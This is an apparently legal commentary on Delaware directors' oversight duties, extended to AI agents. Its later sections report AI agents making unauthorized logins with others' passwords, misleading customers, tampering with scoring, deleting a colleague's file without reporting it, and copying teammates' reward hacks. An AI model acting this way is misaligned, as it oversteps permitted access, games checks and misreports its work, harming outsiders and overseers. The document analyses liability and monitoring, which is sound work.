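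The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). The manual and the audits helped managers run the factories, but the board had no food safety committee and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it, so directors heard about food safety only when managers chose to raise it. The court held that a board must try to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks. Directors have wide freedom in designing the system, but for a company that makes only ice cream, food safety is a mission-critical risk that they cannot leave entirely to managers.

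Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, had a similar gap. It needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its products, and FDA inspectors reported possible violations in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2021. Teligent filed for bankruptcy six weeks after the last report. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for FDA compliance, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings never mentioned it. After the 2016 inspection, the chief executive asked the chief scientific officer whether the next board presentation should include a slide about it, and the officer advised against it.

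The directors argued that they had learned about several inspections. McCormick (2025), in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, was not persuaded, because this showed only that managers could inform the board when they wanted to. She let the claim over the missing system proceed.

She dismissed the claim that the same directors had ignored red flags. Managers had decided what to tell the board, and the chief executive had said that he expected no effect on future approvals. The directors may never have understood how serious the problem was. Shareholders who bring both forms of the claim often face this difficulty, because evidence that a board received no reports of a problem makes it harder to show that the board ignored warnings.

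The claim over the missing system may still reach trial. In August 2026 McCormick allowed the defendants to seek judgment without a trial on only one ground, that the suit came too late.

### Boards that ignored a warning

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. The directors discussed the first crash, which the news media covered extensively, but decided against an internal investigation. In 2021 Judge Morgan Zurn allowed both forms of the claim to proceed.

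The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. Boeing also agreed to have a board committee on aerospace safety and at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to keep the roles of chief executive and board chair separate.

The McDonald's case shows how much an oversight claim depends on the board's response. Directors learned of widespread sexual harassment complaints and of misconduct by David Fairhurst, the head of human resources. In 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the directors because they had responded with new policies, training and other measures.

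Two top salespeople at eXp World Holdings, an online real estate company, allegedly drugged and raped colleagues at company events. One director heard from 20 people about assaults, consulted the company's outside lawyers, and in April 2022 urged the other directors to commission an independent investigation. The board instead chose an internal inquiry led by five employees. Other directors allegedly told her to mind her own business, and a board committee decided not to nominate her for another term.

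In *Los Angeles City Employees' Retirement System v. Sanford*, McCormick (2026) let the case against eXp's directors proceed. She also allowed a claim that the chief executive, who earned money from the two men's sales, had actively covered up their conduct. But she refused to extend oversight duties to a group of controlling shareholders. The allegations remain unproven, and the judge had to assume they were true at this stage.

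A court will not second-guess directors' choice of remedy, even if the remedy fails, but Akin Gump notes that a superficial response may not be enough. The facts at eXp support an inference of bad faith because the directors had specific advice about what an adequate investigation required and allegedly rejected it.

An official investigation is not necessarily a red flag. In Clem v. Skinner (2024), shareholders sued the directors of the pharmacy chain Walgreens over its billing for insulin pens. The board knew about the government's investigation, but there was no evidence that it knew of an actual violation, according to Hogan Lovells (2024). The court also refused to treat warnings about other compliance problems as warnings about the insulin billing.

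### The second Boeing case

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to repair nearby rivets and had not put them back or recorded the removal. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026.

By then the board had the kind of system it had lacked in 2018. It discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with warnings from the reports that these meetings produced. Zurn objected that this approach would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. She rejected the supposed red flags for several reasons:

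- Reports about inexperienced workers and defective parts from suppliers described business problems, not violations of law.
- Reports about workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete also described what managers were doing about it, such as new training.
- Reports about debris left in aircraft and poor control of tools had no demonstrated connection with the door plug.

The certification problem was the shareholders' stronger example, because managers had told the board that two years of effort had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". But in the judge's view the board was monitoring the problem, and directors are not legally liable for failing to solve one.

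Missing removal records were more closely connected to the accident. The board knew that aviation regulators had opened formal compliance actions against Boeing, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what those actions were about. A careful director might have asked, but failing to ask is bad faith only if the director was deliberately avoiding the answer.

Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) draws a three-part test from the ruling. A red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, the directors must consciously ignore it, and the red flag must be closely related to the harm that followed. Yim, Cohen and colleagues say in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the decision may narrow the law. But the same judge had allowed the first Boeing case to proceed,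 and the change in Boeing's board largely explains the different result.

### Legal risks and business risks

Oversight claims concern compliance with the law. Directors do not face them for taking commercial risks that go wrong, even foolish ones. For example, a bakery's directors may be liable if they ignore reports that a new bread contains an illegal additive, but ignoring reports that it is selling badly is a poor business decision.

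The distinction decided a case against SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers hid malicious code in a product update that up to 18,000 customers downloaded. Shareholders alleged that the full board had received no report on cybersecurity in the two years before the attack, and that the company had used the password "solarwinds123". The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the next year. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, and the shareholders had not identified a law that SolarWinds broke, so how much to spend on protection against hackers was a business question.

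That reasoning gives directors a good deal of protection in industries with few specific rules, even though poor security can cost a company as much as a legal violation. The judge left open the possibility that directors could be liable for failing to oversee a business risk if they acted in extreme enough bad faith, but said that no Delaware court had yet imposed oversight liability on that basis.

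In March 2026 Vice Chancellor Lori Will applied the same distinction in *Marchner v. Riley*. B. Riley, a financial company, had invested heavily in a buyout led by a business partner whom the authorities later linked to a fraud at another firm. B. Riley wrote off about $490 million. The supposed red flags included falling profit forecasts and lower credit ratings, which are normal concerns for an investor. The judge held that B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor another company's compliance. When evidence of the fraud emerged, the directors hired two law firms, one after the other, to investigate B. Riley's own involvement.

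### Breaking the law for profit

Directors are also disloyal if they knowingly run the company unlawfully to make more money. Suppose a trucking company's board calculates that overloading its trucks will earn $10 million a year and cost $2 million in fines. The directors cannot defend that plan as a business judgment, because Delaware corporations may pursue only lawful business.

The leading case is In re Massey Energy (2011). An explosion at one of Massey's coal mines in West Virginia had killed 29 miners. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive dominated the board, openly fought with safety regulators and put miners at risk to cut costs. Judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and considered the claims against Massey's directors strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, although he refused to block the company's sale to a competitor. The suit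 failed after the sale because shareholders generally lose the right to sue on a company's behalf when another company buys it.

Shareholders cannot support this claim just by showing that the board set ambitious targets. In the second Boeing case, the shareholders argued that the board had approved production schedules the factories could not meet safely. But they did not allege that the schedules themselves were illegal, and Boeing had repeatedly delayed planned increases when problems arose.

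### Officers

In January 2023, the first of three rulings in the McDonald's case confirmed that officers, like directors, have oversight duties. An officer must make a good-faith effort to set up information systems in their own area, and either deal with red flags or report them to someone more senior. For example, a chief financial officer is responsible for financial controls, but the head of sales generally is not.

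The claim that Teligent's chief executive and chief scientific officer had ignored red flags could proceed, because they knew about the FDA's findings and had allegedly failed to tell the board. The claim against the chief financial officer failed. He had allegedly concealed what the company paid a consultant, but that information would not have alerted the board to the FDA violations.

McCormick also held that officers, like directors, are not liable for failed oversight if they were only grossly negligent.

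### Getting the company's records

A shareholder who suspects a failure of oversight usually starts by asking for company records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a right to inspect them for a proper purpose, which includes investigating possible wrongdoing if the shareholder has some evidence of it. Shareholders need the records because a complaint has to describe what directors knew, and outsiders rarely know that.

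In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. Shareholders can now generally obtain only formal records, such as board and committee minutes, the materials that directors received, and annual financial statements. They normally cannot obtain emails. They must describe their purpose in reasonable detail, and the records must specifically relate to it. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. A court can also order the production of other specific records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

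The change does less harm to a claim that the board had no reporting system, because minutes with no mention of a mission-critical risk are useful evidence. It is a greater obstacle to claims against officers, whose knowledge often appears only in emails. After Teligent's bankruptcy, an administrator controlled the company and could read its managers' messages. One manager wrote, "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig," about an area of a factory that managers wanted to close before FDA inspectors arrived. A shareholder relying on section 220 today would probably never see that message.

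Shareholders cannot fill the gap by demanding evidence in the lawsuit. In 2025 Zurn ruled in the second Boeing case that they had to base their complaint on the section 220 records, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025). The records can also help defendants. Boeing's lawyers used them to show how managers had responded to the problems the shareholders cited.

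### Asking the board to sue

A company's board normally decides whether the company sues. A shareholder who wants to bring a derivative suit must therefore either ask the board to sue (known as making a demand) or show that asking would be futile. Most try to show futility, because the board may refuse a demand and courts usually respect the refusal.

Courts judge futility separately for each director on the board when the suit begins. A director cannot fairly consider a demand if the director:

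- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability
- lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability.

The shareholder may sue without first asking the board if at least half of the directors fail this test. B. Riley's board had nine members, so the shareholder had to show that five failed. The defendants conceded that three did, so he needed two more. Will found that five of the other six directors could decide impartially, and dismissed the case.

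The shareholder must also support the argument with particularized facts, meaning specific facts about what each director knew and did. A statement that "the board ignored safety" is too general. A useful complaint would identify the report, when the directors received it and what they did next. By contrast, a claim in an ordinary Delaware civil suit can proceed if the alleged facts make success reasonably conceivable.

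In oversight cases, shareholders usually rely on the directors' likely liability, so the judge must assess the main claim at the start of the case, without hearing witnesses. If most of the directors joined after the events, the shareholder may fail even with strong evidence, because the new directors face no liability.

The rule can also protect an officer who has behaved badly. The Court of Chancery found a valid claim that Fairhurst, the human resources head at McDonald's, was disloyal, partly because he had allegedly harassed employees himself. But the claims against the directors failed, so the board could decide impartially whether to sue him, and the court dismissed the whole case. The rule did not stop Teligent's administrator because he sued for the company itself and did not need anyone's permission.

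### Exculpation

Section 102(b)(7) allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Delaware adopted it in 1986, after its Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving a hasty sale of their company. Most large companies have such a clause. The clause does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law.

Exculpation does not defeat a genuine oversight claim, because that claim already requires bad faith. It mainly prevents shareholders from falling back on an easier claim. At B. Riley, for example, shareholders in effect alleged that the directors had researched an investment badly, which the charter excused even if true.

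Since 2022, charters have been able to protect certain officers too, but only against claims that shareholders bring for themselves. They cannot protect officers against claims by the company or derivative suits.

### The Meta trial

One oversight case that passed all these filters concerned Facebook, now Meta. In 2012 the company agreed to a Federal Trade Commission order on user privacy. It later emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on millions of users, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty. Shareholders claimed that directors and officers, including Mark Zuckerberg, had failed to oversee compliance with the order and knowingly let the company violate it.

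The shareholders sought $8 billion, and the trial began on July 16, 2025. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2026, called it perhaps the first trial of an oversight claim involving a public company's director. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg testified, so the judge never had to decide whether anyone had acted in bad faith. Under the terms, which became public that November, Meta was to receive $190 million, less than 3% of what the shareholders had sought.

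## Oversight claims against directors and officers over AI agents

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Lawyers at Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* in June that there was still no final decision, and none appears to have followed by early December. Anyone predicting how a judge would treat an AI agent's misconduct therefore has to reason from oversight cases about other products, such as ice cream and aircraft.

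In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that the existing doctrine can handle AI. He thinks AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the legal standard. Directors are still liable only for bad faith, and they do not have to understand how a model works. But a court will look for evidence that they asked who had tested the system, who supervised it and how they would hear about a failure.

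### An illegal act or a business risk

Oversight claims mainly concern a company's violations of law, and an AI agent's misconduct does not always break the law. Zurn's August 2026 Boeing opinion repeats a line from an earlier case: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." If an AI agent signs a bad contract, the company may lose money, but how much to spend on preventing such mistakes is a business decision. If the agent misleads 300 customers, the company may violate a consumer protection law that does not require intent, even though no human did anything deliberate.

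Unauthorized logins are harder to classify. The federal hacking statute requires intent, so the company may not have violated it if nobody knew what the AI agent was doing. The directors could then make the argument that SolarWinds' directors made after hackers attacked that company, that they faced only a business risk. But SolarWinds was the victim of a crime by outsiders, whereas here the company's own software is intruding into someone else's systems.

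If the directors hear about the logins and leave the AI agent running unchanged, their argument weakens because later logins may count as intentional. Their knowledge would also be evidence of bad faith.

It is less clear whether carelessness toward outsiders counts as a legal violation for this purpose. Zurn's examples of legal risk are statutes and regulations, not torts such as negligence. She also wrote that a red flag may show that a company is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma". A shareholder could quote that line in a case where an AI agent's conduct was ruinous but not clearly illegal. Delaware courts have not yet held directors liable on that basis alone.

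### When the board itself must watch

A board has to monitor mission-critical risks itself. Patrick Meson, a corporate lawyer at an investment bank, argues that whether a risk is mission-critical depends on the company. Software that screens for money laundering is mission-critical at a bank, for instance. He thinks the duty almost certainly applies where AI makes central decisions about credit, hiring or insurance.

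A bakery that uses AI to draft emails has not taken on a mission-critical risk, so Meson's further claim that directors' personal exposure begins before a company switches an AI tool on is too broad. In the Blue Bell case, the court asked about food safety, not about the machines that mixed the ice cream. The equivalent for an AI agent is to ask which laws it could break and how central those laws are to the business. OpenAI sells AI agents, and its own agents have broken into another company, so a judge could easily regard controlling them as mission-critical for OpenAI.

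AI can also be critical without breaking any law itself. If a bank relies on software to detect money laundering and it stops working, the bank may fail to file reports the law requires. Matera would expect that bank's board to review the software regularly.

Directors have little guidance on how much monitoring is enough. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) points out that a public company's audit committee must have a charter and independent members, but no comparable baseline exists for AI. The firm concludes that directors cannot be fully confident that they have done enough. But the lack of a baseline helps them in court, because a judge will hesitate to call a modest monitoring system an utter failure when nobody has defined an adequate one. A board is more exposed if separate departments each bought their own AI agents and nobody reports to the board on all of them.

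### Logs that nobody reads

A company's files often already contain the evidence of its AI agent's misconduct. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which an AI agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in the documented incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

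In Delaware, a log entry that directors never read is not a red flag, because they cannot have consciously ignored something they never saw. Zurn quotes an earlier decision that red flags are useful only when "waved in one's face" or visible to a careful observer.

Sending the whole log to the board would not help much either. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn described many of the warnings in that case as "yellow flags". Most reported AI misbehavior is also minor. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports from users. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. If a company's log had the same mix, 1,000 anomalies would include about 34 severe ones, and someone would have to find those before the board could respond.

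A shareholder would therefore do better to allege that the board had no oversight system. The complaint could allege that the board let AI agents do legally sensitive work and made no attempt to ensure that anyone checked the logs or reported serious problems. At OpenAI, for example, the early signals reached an internal team and on-call staff. A shareholder suing its directors would have to show either that the directors learned of such signals or that the board had no system for hearing about them.

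If a director tells managers to keep log summaries out of the board's papers because they might contain something illegal, that deliberate ignorance is good evidence of bad faith.

### When another AI system filters the reports

Some companies use AI to monitor compliance and sort internal complaints. Suppose the travel seller has a second AI system that reads its AI agent's log and passes on the ten most serious entries each week. One week it leaves out an unauthorized login. An oversight claim depends on what the directors themselves knew, so the software's information would not count as theirs. Matera reaches the same result, since a board cannot consciously disregard a warning it never received. Mihailis Diamantis might say that the company knew about the login because it relied on the software to do its thinking, but that would not show that the directors knew.

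Matera instead looks for "secondary red flags", his term for signs that the monitoring system is failing. They include declining accuracy, a sudden drop in alerts, and a mismatch between the system's reports and outside evidence such as whistleblower complaints or regulators' inquiries. Suppose the seller's system reported 40 problems in April and 3 in August, while customer complaints doubled. A director who sees both trends has reason to suspect the system. If the board still does nothing, a court might infer bad faith.

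This is a sensible extension of the doctrine, but little legal authority supports it. Matera cites Stone v. Ritter as a case in which liability depended on directors ignoring repeated violations, although the directors won. The Boeing ruling also requires a close connection between the red flag and the eventual harm. A report that the monitoring system misses unauthorized logins would satisfy that requirement far better than a report that its accuracy has fallen.

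Directors may also claim a defense under Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, which protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, and on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI system is not a person, so it is not an officer, employee or expert. Michael Peregrine and Aaron Sorensen wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in October 2026 that the right to rely on management's reports comes from the board's power to delegate daily operations to managers. By that reasoning, an AI-drafted report is still management's report if a compliance officer has checked and presented it. Directors who read raw AI output would have to argue that it is a company record. In either case, Matera warns that directors must reconsider their reliance from time to time.

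### Deploying an AI agent that is known to cheat

Directors can now look up how often an AI model misbehaves before their company uses it. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

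Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an AI agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

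Suppose every instance of cheating were illegal. If the best model performed 500 independent tasks, the chance of at least one violation would be about 98% (1 − 0.992^500). Any company that used it on a large scale would be almost certain to break the law. A shareholder could argue that the directors knew this and therefore knowingly caused the company to break the law, as Massey's directors allegedly did. Robert Rhee, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, treats knowingly breaking the law as a form of bad faith separate from failed oversight.

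By this argument, the directors of almost every large employer would be disloyal. The board of a company with 30,000 employees can be almost certain that at least one of them will break the law this year, but it does not act in bad faith by employing them. Massey's management had allegedly chosen to violate safety laws to save money, which is much worse than expecting some violations despite efforts to prevent them.

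Two recent cases suggest how a court might decide whether a board acted in bad faith. In one, the second Boeing case, the board knew that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps. The rate of wrong certifications stayed "steady" from 2021 through 2023, but Zurn did not find bad faith, because managers kept working on the causes.

The other case, Brewer v. Turner (2025), concerned overdraft fees at Regions Bank. A former in-house lawyer had warned the directors in a draft complaint that the fees violated federal law. The board hired a law firm to investigate, but the bank allegedly kept charging the fees while it looked for revenue to replace them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Regions Financial Directors Must Face $191 Million Lawsuit* (2025). The bank eventually paid $191 million in penalties and remediation.

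The Court of Chancery let the claim against nine directors proceed but, according to the ABA Banking Journal, dismissed the claims against directors who had left before the warning arrived. Sidley's *When a Whistleblower Complaint Becomes a Board-Level "Red Flag"* (2025) notes that hiring lawyers to investigate does not automatically defeat an inference of bad faith if the company is slow to correct the problem.

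Suppose the travel seller's own tests show its AI agent using passwords without permission in 1% of tasks. At 50,000 tasks a year, the board should expect about 500 unauthorized logins. If the board restricts the agent's access, orders new tests and follows the results, it is in much the same position as Boeing's board, even if some logins continue. If it postpones a $40,000 restriction until after the holiday season because the unrestricted agent sells more rooms, it looks more like the board of Regions. If the directors calculate that the rivals' fares are worth more than any likely damages, they are choosing to break the law for profit.

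Knowing that AI agents commit violations at a certain rate is therefore probably not bad faith by itself, but it makes it much harder for directors to defend doing nothing or delaying a fix to protect revenue.

### What the test rates do not show

Gray Swan's figures measure cheating, most of which is not illegal. Deleting a colleague's file may be a serious mistake but usually breaks no law. A score of 62.8% does not mean a company using the model would break the law in most of its tasks.

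The averages can also hide large differences. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of the runs of each scenario. The company might be able to use the first model safely once it rules out one kind of task, but it would need to supervise the second on every kind of task.

Other tests give different rates. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time in the institute's cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some of the variation may come from how researchers detect cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can both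 be unreliable, so he builds known loopholes into the tasks and has software record when an AI agent uses one.

An AI agent may also behave much worse in a team than it does alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A board that approves a team of AI agents because a single agent has a misbehavior rate of 0.8% may be underestimating the risk.

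*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes work. That is plausible, but a published benchmark score gives directors only general knowledge of a risk. They cannot learn from it how often their company's AI agent will break a particular law. Testing that agent on the company's own work, and sorting the results by type of violation, comes much closer to providing the specific knowledge that a red flag requires.

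Boards might therefore decide it is safer not to test. Zurn worried about a similar effect when Boeing's shareholders used the company's thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Courts can limit the problem by treating a test as evidence of good faith and judging directors by how they responded to the result.

### The comparison with employees

Suppose a delivery company's records suggest that one driver in a hundred will drive drunk this year, but don't show which one. Its directors can keep hiring drivers if they take reasonable steps to prevent drunk driving. They would be in a much worse position if they knew that one particular driver was drunk on one trip in a hundred and left that driver on the road.

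An AI agent resembles the particular driver because copies of the same agent, with the same instructions and access, tend to make the same kinds of mistakes, so the company knows which agent is the problem. The company can also change every copy at once by removing a permission or switching to another model, which no employer can do with 10,000 people. Both points make it harder to excuse a board that tolerates a known rate of violations.

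On the other hand, the company may have no perfect alternative. If human clerks mislead customers in 2% of refund cases and the AI agent does so in 0.8%, replacing the clerks reduces violations, and directors who choose the agent for that reason are trying to obey the law. Few companies could prove the comparison, however, because they do not test their clerks with hundreds of staged temptations. The agent's record may look worse only because the company tested the agent and not the clerks.

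### Officers

Officers are more likely than directors to see an AI agent's logs, so a shareholder may find it easier to show what the officers knew. An officer's oversight duty covers only their own area, so an AI agent's break-ins concern the chief compliance officer but generally not the head of marketing.

Meson argues that a general counsel cannot satisfy the duty merely by approving the vendor's contract, and that a compliance chief cannot do so by certifying that a monitoring program exists without checking that it works. This is good advice but overstates the risk of liability. An officer who honestly believes that the program works may be careless, even grossly so, without acting in bad faith. That honest belief is harder to claim after someone tells the officer that nobody has been checking the logs.

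### Reaching the AI agent's logs

An AI agent's log is not one of the formal records that shareholders can normally obtain under section 220. A court could still order the company to produce it, but the shareholder would first have to prove that the log is essential, which is difficult without knowing what is in it.

Zurn's 2025 ruling on the Boeing records also limits shareholders' use of evidence from parallel lawsuits, according to Today's General Counsel. Shareholders can still use public documents, including a state's complaint or a company's own account of an incident. OpenAI has published a good deal about the warnings that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, so its shareholders would have more public evidence to use than most shareholders do.

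Even a complete log is of limited use to a shareholder suing directors, because it may prove that an AI agent used a stolen password 500 times but will not show that any director knew. A single slide in the board's papers could be more useful to the shareholder than the whole log. The company may need the log more, to find out what went wrong. Even then, Bongiorno and colleagues warn that it can be hard to work out why a model behaved as it did, which makes it harder to fix the problem and to reassure a court.

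### The suits against Adobe and Microsoft

Shareholders have begun to sue directors over AI, but the best-known cases concern how companies trained their models. On April 24, 2026, a shareholder brought a derivative suit in a California federal court against 14 current and former directors and officers of the software company Adobe. The complaint alleges that Adobe knowingly trained its SlimLM models on pirated books, according to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability and insurance. It also alleges that executives took an "ask forgiveness not approval" approach, and it claims breach of fiduciary duty, waste of company assets and violations of federal securities law.

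On June 30, a shareholder filed a similar suit against 14 Microsoft directors and officers in federal court in Washington State. According to The D&O Diary, the shareholder alleges that they let the company violate copyright law and misled investors about its AI products. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, so that state's law governs its directors' duties, and a ruling would not bind Delaware's courts.

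In both cases, humans allegedly chose the training data or approved its use. If the plaintiffs can prove that the directors knew using the data was illegal, they do not need a theory about software that acts on its own. A case about an AI agent would usually lack such a human decision, at least until someone reported the misconduct and the directors let it continue.

Shareholders can also sue over what a company told investors. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York let part of a proposed class action against CVS Health proceed over alleged half-truths about the effects of its AI use, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. Because such a claim concerns disclosure, investors do not have to prove that the board failed to oversee the AI.

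### Insurance and deterrence

Directors rarely pay for oversight failures themselves. Companies buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which covers legal costs, settlements and some judgments. This insurance is especially important in a derivative suit because Delaware generally does not let a company reimburse directors for damages they owe to the company itself.

Insurers worry about "silent AI", meaning AI risks that a policy covers even though nobody considered them when pricing it. The D&O Diary uses the Microsoft suit as an example. A D&O policy would not normally cover copyright infringement, but it may cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing the infringement. Similarly, an AI agent's break-in could lead to an insured claim against the board.

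Some insurers have written exclusions for AI-related claims. According to the D&O Diary, they probably can't impose many of them while they are competing hard for customers, but that will probably change when the market tightens. A board should read the wording closely, because an exclusion for any claim "arising from" the use of AI could remove cover for nearly every suit over an AI agent, whereas one limited to copyright would not. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, a commentary on directors' personal exposure, recommends updating both insurance policies and companies' promises to reimburse their directors.

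Many insurance policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a final judgment establishes it. Directors therefore have a strong incentive to settle before a judge rules on bad faith, which is one reason so few of these claims reach a verdict.

All this supports the view that oversight claims do little to deter misconduct by AI agents. In March 2026 the Court of Chancery finished hearing evidence in the Blue Bell case, more than a decade after people died from the company's contaminated ice cream. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors' testimony had raised the court's eyebrows, but still called proving bad faith "seemingly insurmountable". If bad faith is that hard to prove when people died, it will be even harder to prove when an AI agent acted without orders and nobody read its log.

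Matera does not really answer this objection. He shows that courts can apply the old standard to AI, but a workable standard can still deter very little. His best reply is that AI systems leave detailed records, which may make it easier to prove that directors ignored a problem. Those records help only if they reach the board and the shareholder can obtain them.

A negligence standard would deter more carelessness, but it could also make directors reject useful AI agents, because the directors would risk their own money while shareholders received most of the benefit. It would also leave the largest gap in place. An oversight claim recovers the company's losses, so if an AI agent harms outsiders who cannot successfully sue, the company may have no loss for a shareholder to recover. Stronger claims for victims or larger public penalties would address that problem more directly.

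### The three warnings at the travel seller

Under fact (d), three warnings about the travel seller's AI agent reached the compliance team, but none reached the board. A claim that the directors ignored red flags would almost certainly fail, because the team's knowledge does not count as theirs in an oversight claim. It may still count as the company's knowledge when the rival sues.

A shareholder could still argue that the board had no reporting system. The result would depend largely on the minutes. If a committee received regular reports on the AI agent, and the company had a rule for passing on serious warnings, the directors should win even though the rule failed three times. If the minutes never mention the AI agent and the compliance team decided for itself what the board should hear, the seller's case looks more like Blue Bell's. The shareholder would also have to show that the risk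 was mission-critical. That is plausible for misleading customers about refunds, because refunds are central to selling travel, but less so for logging in to a rival's website.

The head of compliance faces more legal risk than the directors. If that officer understood from the warnings that the AI agent was using other people's passwords, and concealed the warnings, a court could infer bad faith. An officer who thought the warnings were about minor technical faults was at most careless. Even a strong claim might not proceed, because directors who knew nothing could probably decide impartially whether the company should sue the officer, and a court would then leave the decision to them.

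The forbidden refund and the $70,000 hotel contract are also unlikely to cover the cost of a derivative suit, so a shareholder would probably sue only if the rival or a regulator had won much more from the company.

Once the rival's complaint reaches the directors, they know what the AI agent allegedly did and should find out whether it is still doing it. If they investigate promptly and restrict its access, they face little risk of liability even if the first fix fails. If they learn that the logins are continuing but keep the agent running through the summer because bookings are up, a shareholder who sues later will have a much stronger case.

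## What monitoring a court might accept as reasonable

No US court appears to have decided how closely a company must monitor an AI agent. A judge would probably compare the company's monitoring with other companies' practices, prosecutors' expectations for compliance programs, and governments' published AI frameworks. What is reasonable also depends on the kind of case, because the same monitoring can be enough to protect the directors from liability but not the company.

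### Three standards for the same system

| | Negligence claim | Oversight claim | Criminal enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct matters | The company's | Each director's or officer's | The company's |
| Standard | Reasonable care | A good-faith effort | An effective compliance program |
| Who applies it | Usually a jury | A Delaware judge | Prosecutors, then a sentencing judge |
| Cost of falling short | Damages for the victim | Damages for the company | A likelier charge or a larger fine |

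Suppose the travel seller's board receives a report on the AI agent every quarter, including what reviewers found in a sample of its actions. The directors are making a good-faith effort, so an oversight claim against them should fail. But nobody paid for the $40,000 restriction, so the AI agent can still open the shared file of passwords. That makes the company careless under the Carroll Towing test.

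Conversely, engineers might have restricted the access on their own initiative while the board never asked about the AI agent. The company would have been careful about passwords, but its directors would still have had no way of hearing about a different problem, as at Blue Bell.

A compliance program is the set of rules, people and checks a company uses to try to prevent and detect lawbreaking. It is not a defense at trial, as the Hilton case shows, but it affects whether prosecutors bring a charge, what settlement they offer and how large the fine is. Prosecutors ask whether the program is well designed, has enough money and authority, and works in practice.

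Prosecutors consider how the compliance program worked at the time of the offense and how it works when they decide on charges, so a company can earn credit for repairs it made in between. In a negligence case, only the care the company took before the harm counts. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a victim from using later repairs to prove negligence, but the victim may use them for some other purposes. A company that finds a fault in its monitoring therefore has little legal reason to delay the repair.

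### Industry custom

A company that monitors its AI agents as its competitors do has some evidence of reasonable care, but that evidence is not conclusive. In The T.J. Hooper, a case about tugboats, Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Companies that deploy AI agents have little custom to follow yet. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites KPMG figures that put the share of organizations that had deployed AI agents at about 11% in early 2025 and 42% by that autumn, so most deployers have had little time to learn what works. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* predicts that the break-in at Hugging Face will lead to a wider expectation of reasonable protective measures, because such incidents now look foreseeable, but that expectation does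 not settle which measures are reasonable.

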